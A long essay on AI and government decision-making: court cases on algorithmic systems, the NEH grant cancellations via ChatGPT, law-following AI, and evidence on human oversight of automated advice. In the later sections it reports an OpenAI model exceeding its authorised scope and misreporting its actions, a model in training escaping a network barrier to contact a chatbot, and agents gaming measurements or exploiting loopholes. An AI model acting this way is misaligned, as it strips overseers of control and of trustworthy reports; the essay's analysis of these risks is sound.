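In February 2020 a court in The Hague used similar reasoning to stop SyRI, a Dutch system for finding possible benefit and tax fraud that was separate from the childcare benefits model. SyRI combined personal data from several public bodies and produced reports on people it flagged as high-risk. A report did not itself impose a penalty, but officials could keep it for up to two years and use it to start an investigation. The court held that a report still significantly affected a person's private life.

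The judges in the SyRI case accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had not disclosed the risk indicators or the model, and people did not learn that the system had processed their data. The court could not check the government's description of how SyRI worked, or whether the system discriminated against people in the poor neighbourhoods where officials had used it. It found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance and violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

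A court reviewing measure B, the restrictions in certain districts, would readily accept that preventing hospital admissions is an important aim. It would probably also find that the restrictions help, if infections are concentrated there. The minister could argue that the voluntary measure C is not enough because it would prevent 5,000 admissions instead of 8,000, but a judge might ask about options the system never ranked, such as testing and sick pay in the same districts. Since the score doesn't account for who bears the restrictions, it doesn't show that B strikes a fair balance. Because most of the residents belong to one minority, the minister would also need evidence that infection rates justified the boundaries and that she had considered the effect on the minority before deciding.

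Judges have rejected a similar measure before. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), a federal judge in California struck down San Francisco's plague quarantine of Chinatown. The boundaries left out buildings occupied by people who weren't Chinese, and the judge also thought that confining thousands of people together could spread the disease. But Covid-19 cases show that a minister may have wide freedom when restrictions apply generally. In *Dolan* (2020), the English Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge to the first national lockdown.

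### Reasons and fair procedure

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for decisions, but statutes and the duty to act fairly often require them. A minister can explain why she accepted a forecast without understanding every step of the calculation. But if her only reason for choosing an option is that the system ranked it first, she hasn't explained why its benefits justify the burden. If a language model drafts her reasons after she has decided, they might not be the reasons she actually had.

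People affected by a decision may also need enough information to challenge the advice behind it. In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), a drug company challenged guidance restricting the use of its Alzheimer's treatment. NICE, the body that recommends treatments to the National Health Service, had used a spreadsheet to estimate whether the drug was worth its cost. NICE gave the company a version that it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that this was unfair because the company could not change the assumptions and see how the result changed.

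*Eisai* would help someone challenging an optimising system, because the system's owner can usually share a working copy. It is less clear what a ministry would have to disclose about a language model it rents from a supplier. To repeat the ministry's question, people would need access to the same model and the exact prompt and documents, and they might still get a different answer.

Consultation can also be flawed if a system discards options too early. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), a London council consulted residents on cutting help with local tax bills but implied there was no alternative. The UK Supreme Court held that the council should have mentioned the options it had rejected and explained why it rejected them. A ministry that consulted only on a system's top-ranked option could make the same mistake.

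### Arbitrary and capricious action

In the United States, courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that these would do much good. The Court ruled against the agency for failing to consider requiring airbags alone.

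An agency acts arbitrarily under this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or ignores an important part of the problem. It also fails the test if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. An agency that used the epidemic ranking without considering who would bear the restrictions might well have ignored an important part of the problem.

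American courts already apply the standard to computer models. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the use of a general air pollution model for one industrial chemical because the model treated the chemical as a gas, although it does not behave like one at normal outdoor temperatures. The judges did not object to models in general, and US courts usually give agencies considerable freedom to make technical predictions.

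The reasons an agency gives must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, appeared contrived. This requirement matters more now that agencies can produce plausible reasons for thousands of decisions in an afternoon.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) gives the court's account of how this happened. By law, the chairperson of the National Endowment for the Humanities awards grants after a council of outside experts has reviewed the applications. Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took control of the cancellations. They worked for the Department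 of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the president's office, and had no experience with grants or the humanities.

The president had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the endowment's staff had already rated grants for links to it. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that staff had rated as having no link. For each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

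ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a project on ancient Jewish texts. It also flagged a plan to digitise African-American newspapers because this would preserve underrepresented voices. Congress had expressly told the endowment to support work on the culture of minority communities, so one of the statute's own purposes became a reason to cancel. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is plausible, but she cited no test of it, and asking whether a project related "at all" to an undefined term would have produced many positive answers anyway.

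The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He objected to some of the cancellations but wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. DOGE staff then sent the letters from outside the endowment's email system, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The letters mentioned the president's agenda and the need to save money, but not ChatGPT's reasons.

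None of the 27 documents the government first disclosed mentioned AI, so the people who sued might never have learned about ChatGPT from them. The court found the record incomplete and ordered more disclosure, which produced about 3,700 further documents.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. Congress had given DOGE no power to make the decisions. The government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by cancelling grants because of the views it associated with them. It had also violated equal protection by disqualifying projects for the mere presence of characteristics such as race or sex, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports. Fox's keyword list included "BIPOC" and "gay". The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, notes that there was no search for "white" or "heterosexual".

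McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued emergency orders suggesting that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in a specialised court for money claims, and the plaintiffs could win without this argument. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an agency with the proper power may rely on a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT may also have mattered less than the publicity suggests. Only about 40 grants from the Biden administration survived, and an endowment official testified that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

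McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations and not to give the money to anyone else. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 5 August McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be set aside for possible legal fees. The plaintiffs in one of the two combined lawsuits are separately appealing against the dismissal of their claims over closed offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026).

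In November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in a related case about cancelled grants to University of California researchers, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Agencies in that case had searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The refusal leaves in place a lower court's finding that the cancellations probably violated free speech, but it is not a ruling on the merits and does not decide the appeal against McMahon's judgment.

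## Whether legal limits can be built into the system

Courts usually step in only after an unlawful decision has taken effect. McMahon ruled on the humanities grants more than a year after the government cancelled them. It would be better if a system never recommended an unlawful policy. Designers could write the law into its code, have a second model check each proposal, or train the system to refuse unlawful instructions.

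### Writing statutes as code

Suppose a statute gives a heating grant to anyone aged 66 or over with an income below £20,000 a year. A programmer can write this as:

eligible = (age ≥ 66) and (income < 20,000)

Some legal limits on ministers are just as easy to build into the system. If a statute allows a licence fee of £50 to £100, a hard constraint can remove every fee outside that range before the system ranks the options.

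Even the line for the heating grant requires choices that the statute may have left open. Income could mean last year's or this year's, before or after tax. Robodebt went wrong in measuring income, because the statute required earnings to be counted by the fortnight and the program used an annual average. Someone also has to update the code whenever parliament amends the statute.

Reichman and Sartor (2021) explain in *Algorithms and Regulation* that tax and social security law is suited to being built into a program because its drafters tried to leave officials little discretion. They warn that strict application can still defeat a statute's purpose, for instance when a claimant is clearly in need but the wording doesn't cover her. A court might then look to the statute's purpose or to the constitution, but the program would have no instructions for doing either.

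Other legal tests have no obvious translation into code. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government limit the right to private life if this is "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as protecting health. A programmer might treat a restriction as unnecessary if a milder measure achieves at least a certain share of its benefit. In the epidemic example, the voluntary measure C avoids 5,000 hospital admissions and the district restrictions of measure B avoid 8,000, so C achieves 62.5% of B's benefit. The program would therefore exclude B if the threshold were 60% but allow it if the threshold were 65%. The Convention doesn't set a threshold, so whoever chooses it determines whether B is allowed.

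The word "reasonable" causes the same difficulty. Reichman and Sartor argue that such standards require someone to weigh interests and values in the circumstances of the case. They add that code also works badly when several rules apply and no further rule determines which prevails.

Some researchers have tried a middle course, which the computer scientist Katie Atkinson presented at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they draw a legal argument as a graph that links each finding to the conclusions it supports. They have done this for American trade secret law, the ownership of wild animals and the European right to a fair trial. A reader can follow such an argument step by step, but a graph for measure B would need a box labelled "no milder measure is enough", and someone would still have to decide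 whether that is true.

### Checking proposals with a second model

A language model can work with a word like "necessary" without a programmer turning it into a number. A ministry could give each proposal to a second model, along with the relevant statutes and judgments, and ask whether the proposal is lawful.

Models have improved quickly at legal tasks. LegalBench consists of 162 mostly short exercises, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay. Lawfare reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, scores almost 20 percentage points higher on it than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. In 2022 GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, but in spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades.

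Answering open research questions has proved harder. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools on 202 questions about US law. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The tests date from 2024, so current systems may do much better.

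These results don't show how often a system would err at the job a ministry needs done. Exam questions supply the facts, whereas lawyers arguing about measure B would dispute how the epidemic will spread. A system that scores well on one country's law may not do so on another's. Neel Guha, who led the work on LegalBench, told the workshop that users of any such test should also ask whether its questions resemble real work and whether they have leaked into the models' training data. Court judgments are an imperfect guide too, because judges often leave out part of their reasoning. A ministry would do better to test a checker on its own past decisions, including some that courts later quashed.

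Even a low error rate might be too high if the checker works alongside a program that searches through many options. Suppose the checker misses 2% of unlawful proposals. A minister who asks about one unlawful plan will probably get a warning. But if the search produces 200 unlawful variants of measure B, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one variant gets through is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If that variant also has the highest score, the system will recommend it. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, since a checker that misunderstands one variant will probably misunderstand its near-copies. This correlation could make the result better or worse.

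Two models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. If the first cites a repealed section of a statute, the second model, used to check it, may treat that section as valid. Giving the second model an up-to-date copy of the statute should prevent this error, but not a misinterpretation that both models share.

### Law-following AI

Designers could train the system itself to stay within the law, instead of having its proposals checked from outside. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, which it defines as future systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for them. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get that person into trouble.

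O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to design agents that fulfil those duties. They care most that agents obey the constitution, the criminal law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm. They don't demand obedience to every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk where the law is unclear.

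They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. A human official who breaks the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit, but neither threat deters an AI agent. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will usually pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff acted on a note they believed, and in some states the government itself is immune.

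A government would therefore have to test how well an agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive role, and could use it only if it reached a minimum score. Courts could also set aside orders from an agent that had not been trained to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of simply banning AI agents from government, partly because officials may need trusted systems to supervise untrusted ones.

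### Whose reading of the law

An agent that follows the law needs a way to decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own judgement might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores improper ways of influencing the outcome, such as bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. However, many rules that bind a government never come before a court, so the agent may have little to base a prediction on.

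In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. AI agents that had to accept these interpretations would offer little protection against a president who wanted to break the law. But if the agents could reject them, software would be overruling an elected president on a legal question that no judge had decided. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this problem open.

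Participants at the Cambridge workshop asked whether an agent should follow the wording of a statute or its purpose. Under a statute that lets the minister close "schools" in an epidemic, an agent might refuse to close nurseries if it followed the wording but agree if it followed the purpose. Human officials disagree about such questions too, but a government that used one model everywhere would apply the same answer everywhere. A single judge could then change the behaviour of every agent, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges. Abiri proposes special AI courts, whose rulings would provide examples for training.

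Some laws are unjust, and a law-following agent would apply them. Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits for years, so an agent that predicted their rulings would have demanded the same ruinous repayments as officials did. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that lawful acts can be immoral, but argue that values chosen by the developer have less legitimacy than law. In early 2024 Google's Gemini, instructed to make its pictures more diverse, produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many people concluded that the company was imposing its politics. Ethics has no equivalent of the elected legislators who pass laws or the courts that settle disagreements about them.

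That argument is good in a democracy but much weaker in the United Arab Emirates, where an agent that followed the law would follow rules that no elected parliament had made. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that the law should be the only constraint, so a developer could still train an agent to object to cruelty that is legal.

### Whether training can make a system obey

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced agent will do what its developers intend, including follow the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law for treating something as a legal actor without making it a legal person. She is more doubtful about the technical part, because a trained system is not conventional code and nobody can reduce its behaviour to fixed rules.

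A test score may also be misleading. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes between a system that behaves lawfully and one that regards itself as bound by the law, and warns that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose. It quotes a thought experiment about an AI that knows every law and aims to make as much profit as is legally possible. Such a system would probably find loopholes nobody had thought of. An AI policy adviser told to maximise a score "within the law" could likewise exploit loopholes in the rules governing a minister's powers.

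In September 2026 OpenAI provided some evidence about how well current systems keep to limits. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

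Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The press reports don't give figures for how often the model exceeded its limits, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was.

On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around a technical barrier meant to keep it offline. It found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

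These cases are a strong reason not to rely on instructions alone when a system can act for a government. Public bodies also have limited powers, and an agent that sent out benefit demands without permission could make its ministry exceed them. Withholding access to the payment system is safer than telling the agent not to use it, although the September incident shows that technical barriers can also have gaps.

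The evidence is much less relevant when a system only gives advice. A system that can only write memos can't close a school, even if it follows instructions poorly, and OpenAI's tests did not examine whether the model's legal analysis was correct. But the model's inaccurate reports about its own work do matter for advice. If a system writes in a memo that it checked all the relevant judgments, officials should confirm this from a log of the documents it opened.

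### Günther's two false ideals

Even if all these technical problems were solved, the German legal scholar Klaus Günther would object to the goal. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026), he criticises two ideals that he thinks encourage the use of AI in government: a law so precise that it gives a single correct answer in every case, and compliance so complete that nobody can break the law.

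He takes an example from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who imagined a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one driver with twelve years' experience, on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Parliament would set only the general goal of safe traffic, and AI would use personal data to work out a rule for each driver. The car could then enforce the rule itself.

Günther gives two warnings about such a system, the first of which concerns power. The state would hold a great deal of information about each citizen, while citizens would not know how it used their data or which rules applied to their neighbours. Citizens could hardly unite against a rule that applied to only one of them. The real lawmaking would also move from parliament to the executive, which would run the system.

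Günther's second warning is that people who never have to decide whether to obey the law may lose the ability to demand reasons, judge whether a rule fits a situation and criticise bad rules. Citizens in a democracy need these abilities because they are supposed to make the law as well as obey it. He also fears that a society without disobedience will find it harder to change unjust laws. These effects are plausible, but he offers them as possibilities and does not measure any such decline.

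Günther's argument is mainly about laws addressed to citizens. Making it impossible for a minister to exceed her powers is less worrying than making it impossible for a citizen to exceed a speed limit, but his criticism of the first ideal applies to both. If the question of whether a policy is "necessary in a democratic society" has no single correct answer that a machine could find in advance, it is an overstatement to say that a system recommends only lawful policies.

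A more modest claim is that machines can catch plain illegality before a lawyer looks at a proposal. A checker could flag a fee above the legal maximum, a citation to a section that parliament has repealed, or a decision that the statute gives to someone else. Such checks require neither of Günther's ideals, and he accepts that technical aids are a question of degree. He sees little reason to object to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car, or to judges using AI tools when they assess negligence.

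The modest version also tolerates errors better. A false alarm wastes some of a lawyer's time. A missed problem does little harm if the lawyer examines the proposal just as carefully without a warning, but it could do serious harm if officials start to treat the absence of a warning as legal clearance.

An automated checker might well have caught Robodebt's unlawful use of annual income averages. But officials went ahead despite lawyers' warnings, and they could have ignored a program's warning just as easily unless it also went to someone outside the department.

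## How well human reviewers correct automated advice

Officials can ignore good advice, as the officials behind Robodebt ignored their lawyers, or accept advice that is wrong. Many governments rely on human reviewers to catch bad recommendations, and researchers have tested in experiments how well people do this.

### What counts as control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for control. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, but the conditions also fit policy advice.

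The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The epidemic ranking fails this condition, even with the minister's signature, because it would stay the same however unequal the restrictions became.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that they are responsible for its effects. If the supplier understands only the model, the ministry's analyst only the data and the minister only the summary, nobody has the understanding that tracing requires.

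A system could meet both conditions without anyone approving each output. For example, car brakes that respond reliably to what the driver wants are under her control even if software applies them.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, looked more closely at the reviewer. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer needs four things to do this:

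1. Causal power, meaning that the reviewer can actually change the outcome.
2. Epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.
3. Self-control, meaning the ability to decide on an action and carry it out.
4. Fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

If an organisation routinely ignores a reviewer's objections, the reviewer has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that isn't connected to anything. A reviewer's self-control can also fail if the job is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work may encourage the right intentions, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop a reviewer with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

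According to Sterz and colleagues, a reviewer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. These conditions can help identify Elish's moral crumple zones, where an organisation wrongly blames a reviewer who lacked one of the three.

### When review reduces the number of errors

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions will make mistakes. A simple model shows when review still helps. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good ones that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose that all errors count equally, that a good decision replaces every rejected bad recommendation, and that a bad decision replaces every rejected good one. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

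*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of recommendations the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share the reviewer spoils. The results below are for 1,000 recommendations, with *e* = 5% and *f* = 2%.

| | No review | Review with *d* = 20% | Review with *d* = 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 0 | 19 | 19 |
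| Total errors | 50 | 59 | 39 |

The reviewer wrongly rejects one good recommendation in 50. Because there are 19 times as many good recommendations as bad ones, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the bad ones to correct more errors than they introduce.

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its recommendations. If the system's error rate (*e*) falls below about 2% while the reviewer still wrongly overrides 2% of good recommendations (*f*), she will introduce more errors than she corrects, even if she catches every bad recommendation.

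The result also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a bad recommendation does twice as much harm as rejecting a good one, the reviewer who catches only 20% reduces total harm, because the 10 errors she prevents count as 20, and she causes 19. The result also depends on whether a reviewer who recognizes a bad recommendation knows what to do instead. If the reviewer with *d* = 60% finds a good replacement only half the time, she corrects 15 errors and causes 19, so the total rises from 50 to 54.

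The model also shows why a low rate of disagreement proves little about reviewers until someone measures how often the system is wrong. The Polish clerks questioned fewer than 1% of the recommendations for allocating employment resources. If 5% of the recommendations were bad, the clerks caught fewer than a fifth of them, even if every objection was justified. But if only 0.5% were bad, they could have caught them all.

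### Experiments with officials and professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias in the Netherlands. They gave participants a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs, along with a prediction of the teachers' performance and other information that conflicted with it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

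In the first study, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from an expert. A second study, with 904 participants, confirmed this. It also found selective adherence, meaning that participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third study also gave the algorithm no extra trust, but they did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants.

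The study on automation bias compared two sources of advice and found that people don't defer to a machine more than to an expert, though they may still defer too much to both.

Selective adherence can make review harmful to one group even when it reduces errors overall. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 recommendations concern a minority, and that each half contains 25 bad ones. The reviewer catches 60% of the bad recommendations about the majority but only 20% of those about the minority, and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones in both groups. On average, errors fall from 25 to 19.5 for the majority but rise from 25 to 29.5 for the minority. Total errors fall from 50 to 49, so anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the review had helped.

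In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The researchers programmed one version of the system to be fair, while the other discriminated.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less gender-biased with the fair system, though their own biases still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, many participants seem to have had the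 power to intervene but not the fitting intentions. Reviewers may also miss discrimination in a single decision because it is often visible only across many cases.

Reviewers did better in a real government office. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse use a program that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the program display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Unlike reviewers who see only a system's output, these staff could compare the score with what the caller told them and with the family's records.

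The wider evidence is mixed, as Sterz and colleagues also conclude. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat that benchmark when people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall below it when the AI was better. This is awkward for governments, which often buy a system because they expect it to outperform their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it.

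The design of a system can help its human reviewers. Sterz and colleagues describe experiments in which a system offers a set of answers that very probably contains the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, people decided more accurately when they had to choose from the set. But these tasks had correct answers, so the method is of little use for questions that don't, such as whether cleaner rivers are worth higher water bills.

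### Advice from language models

Most of this research studied advice in the form of scores or simple predictions. Language models also give reasons, which a reader may find convincing even when the conclusion is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The gap was probably wider on the three cases with errors, since both groups received correct advice on the other three. The trial is small, but it suggests that training alone doesn't make people reliable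 reviewers.

The psychologists Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran larger experiments for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), with 1,372 participants in all. Participants solved reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who had used the assistant were also more confident, even after it had misled them. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers reduced the problem but did not remove it.

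By those figures, people gained from access to the assistant as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, so using it was reasonable. But a reviewer adds something only by noticing when the advice is wrong.

More information doesn't always help a reviewer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model, some with explanations. The explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they came with links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. A minister's staff might therefore learn more from checking cited documents than from asking the model for a longer explanation.

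Language models can also defend their advice when a reviewer questions it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training the models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. The models persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

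By June 2026, the best AI systems could beat skilled human persuaders. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford University and other institutions report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In the review model, a persuasive system makes the reviewer reject fewer bad recommendations (lower *d*) but also fewer good ones (lower *f*). If persuasion lowered *d* from 60% to 20% and *f* from 2% to 0.5%, total errors would rise from 39 to about 45, still fewer than the 50 without review. If *f* fell only to 1.5%, there would be about 54 errors, more than without review. The outcome therefore depends on whether the system is as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right, and the finding that persuasion and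 accuracy can conflict is a reason to worry.

The persuasion experiments tested members of the public, who usually had no staff to check the claims. The systems were also used to persuade people, whereas a ministry would presumably ask for neutral advice. But an official who disagrees with a recommendation and asks the system to defend it starts a debate that she may be likely to lose even if she is right.

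### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Despite such results, governments keep requiring human oversight. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials must remain free to depart from the system's advice, and a third group requires meaningful human involvement.

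Green's criticism can be set out as an argument:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms in sensitive decisions on the condition that people oversee them.
2. The available evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training has consistently solved the problem.
3. The condition therefore provides much less protection than it promises.
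4. So the policies give false assurance. They make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame from the agencies and suppliers who chose them to the staff who operate them.

The second premise fits most of the experiments, although the call staff in Allegheny County are an exception. It also describes reviewers as organisations now use them. A reviewer with ten minutes and the original records may do much better than one with ten seconds and a score.

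The conclusion about false assurance holds only if governments would have used the system less, or tested it more carefully, without the promise of oversight. A survey of policies can't show this, because a government that wants to cut costs might have adopted the system even without a reviewer. However, the South Wales police's defence in *Bridges*, that officers checked every match, fits the pattern Green describes.

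His argument is a reason to test reviewers before relying on them, and he wants institutions to be responsible for showing that oversight works. But it doesn't imply that a government should simply take away reviewers' power to disagree, as Australia did in its care system for older people.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

A trained assessor first interviews older Australians who want publicly funded help at home and records their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool "uses a rules-based algorithm" to sort people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. A second algorithm determines how urgently they need help.

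The tool has been used to set funding under the new Support at Home programme since 1 November 2025. The programme has eight levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a one-level mistake can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

The day before the launch, the health department sent out a new manual on when assessors could override the result. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the integrated assessment tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, show that assessors could still recommend short-term programmes or residential care, but were not allowed to change anyone's ongoing level of home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. An official called an assessment delegate still formally decided the level, but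 had to use the method set out in the rules, so the decision was close to a choice in name only. The assessor had met the person and might know that the result was wrong, but could not change it.

The department had collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial and used them to build the algorithm. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department and said its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding.

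The government argued that removing the override would make assessments more consistent. Assessors had much more discretion under the previous programme. Senator Nita Green told parliament in July 2026 that level 4, then the highest level, made up about 20% to 25% of packages approved nationally in 2024–25 but as much as 60% in some jurisdictions, according to OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). The government took this as a sign that people with similar needs received different help depending on where they lived. Senator Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens replied that people in some places might simply have greater needs. The percentages alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

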